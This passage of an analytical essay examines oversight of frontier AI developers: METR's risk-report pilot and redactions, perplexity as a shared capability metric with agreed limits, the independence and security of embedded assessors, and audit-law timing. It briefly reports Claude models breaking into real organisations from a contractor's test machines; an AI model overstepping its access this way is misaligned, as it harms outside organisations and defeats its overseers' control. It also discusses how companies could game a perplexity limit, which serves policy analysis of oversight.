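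Each company received a private report and could approve which confidential evidence METR made public, as METR explained in a thread reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. This addresses the worry readers might have that the most damaging evidence was removed. Rivals could use similar statements to tell each other whether withheld information matters without revealing it.

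METR's four-week pilot studied agents inside the companies and didn't cover contractors. Claude models broke into real organisations from the test machines of one contractor, Irregular, in January, before the pilot, and again from April, after it, but METR had no particular reason to look at a contractor's network. The report therefore gave developers no new grounds for trusting their contractors.

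A single month's assessment goes out of date as companies change their models. In June, while evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained updated answers from OpenAI to key parts of the pilot's questionnaire. This is an easy way to repeat part of the assessment, though the answers are still the company's own statements. METR had less freedom to publish this time. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post (METR, 2026).

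### A number that rivals could compare

OpenAI suggests that developers publish the perplexity of their base models, which would let rivals track one another's progress without on-site inspections. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the figures as log-perplexity, where zero would mean perfect prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model, which began producing important mathematical results, about 0.76. OpenAI expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. It proposes that developers agree on limits and cross each one only after reaching a stated goal in understanding and monitoring their systems.

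This has the form of a good conditional promise because it names a quantity and what has to happen before anyone goes further. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft has already followed OpenAI's example. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data and got 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into the pieces a model predicts, so their figures are directly comparable.

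Other companies' figures may not be comparable, because their models may split text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose one model scores 0.80 per piece and its pieces average four bytes, while another scores 0.90 and its pieces average five, with lower scores being better. Per byte, the first scores 0.20 and the second 0.18, so the second model is better although its published figure looks worse. Reporting the score per byte, as Microsoft suggests, would solve this. Companies would also need a common set of test data that none of them had trained on. OpenAI used its internal code, which it probably can't share with everyone.

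Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after pre-training, which can be large. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's own graph, despite almost three years of progress between them. Thezvi concludes that OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from later training and from teaching models to reason, with one larger model as an exception. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of these gains. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness and wants to use perplexity alongside other measurements.

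A developer now gains prestige from a low score, but under a binding limit it might prefer its model to look slightly worse. It could arrange this by leaving text similar to the test data out of training. Partners would need an assessor inside each company to confirm which model the company had measured and what that model was trained on. None of this has happened yet, because nobody has agreed to a limit. Anthropic hadn't published comparable figures when thezvi wrote, and he thought legal restrictions after its stock market listing might prevent it from doing so before December 14.

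### Who the assessor depends on

METR says it accepts no payment for risk assessments, but that the companies give it access to models and free usage. In August it reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It therefore depends on the companies more for access than for money. A company that dislikes a report can decline the next assessment, and an assessor whose work depends on inside access would lose a great deal.

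Other assessors have closer commercial ties. Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture, for its evaluations, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire reportedly turned down a chance to be bought by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

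The companies have secrets to protect, and an assessor could take what it learns to a rival or have it stolen. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either would reduce leaks. But being observed might make staff less willing to speak, and the ban would stop the same person from comparing two partners, a comparison that a joint plan needs.

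Using the same organisation everywhere also has a drawback. If METR's methods fail to detect a problem at Anthropic, they will probably fail to detect it at OpenAI. But assessors with different methods are scarce, and Apollo's project takes six people four months just to examine four claims about one company.

A legal duty to undergo audits, such as the one in Illinois SB 315, stops a company from ending an assessment that has become awkward, but it doesn't by itself make the auditor independent. Publicly traded companies choose and pay their financial auditors, and regulators have needed detailed conflict-of-interest rules to make that arrangement tolerable. An AI audit law needs similar rules, as well as a right to publish and the common standard that the White House accord lacks. A state law also can't bind every rival whose restraint a plan depends on.

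The timing of legal audits matters as much as their quality. An auditor who comes once a year would discover a breach six months late on average, which is too late to enforce a 14-day waiting period or a six-week delay. A law could address this by requiring companies to notify the auditor before they start a large training run or change a safeguard the auditor has tested.
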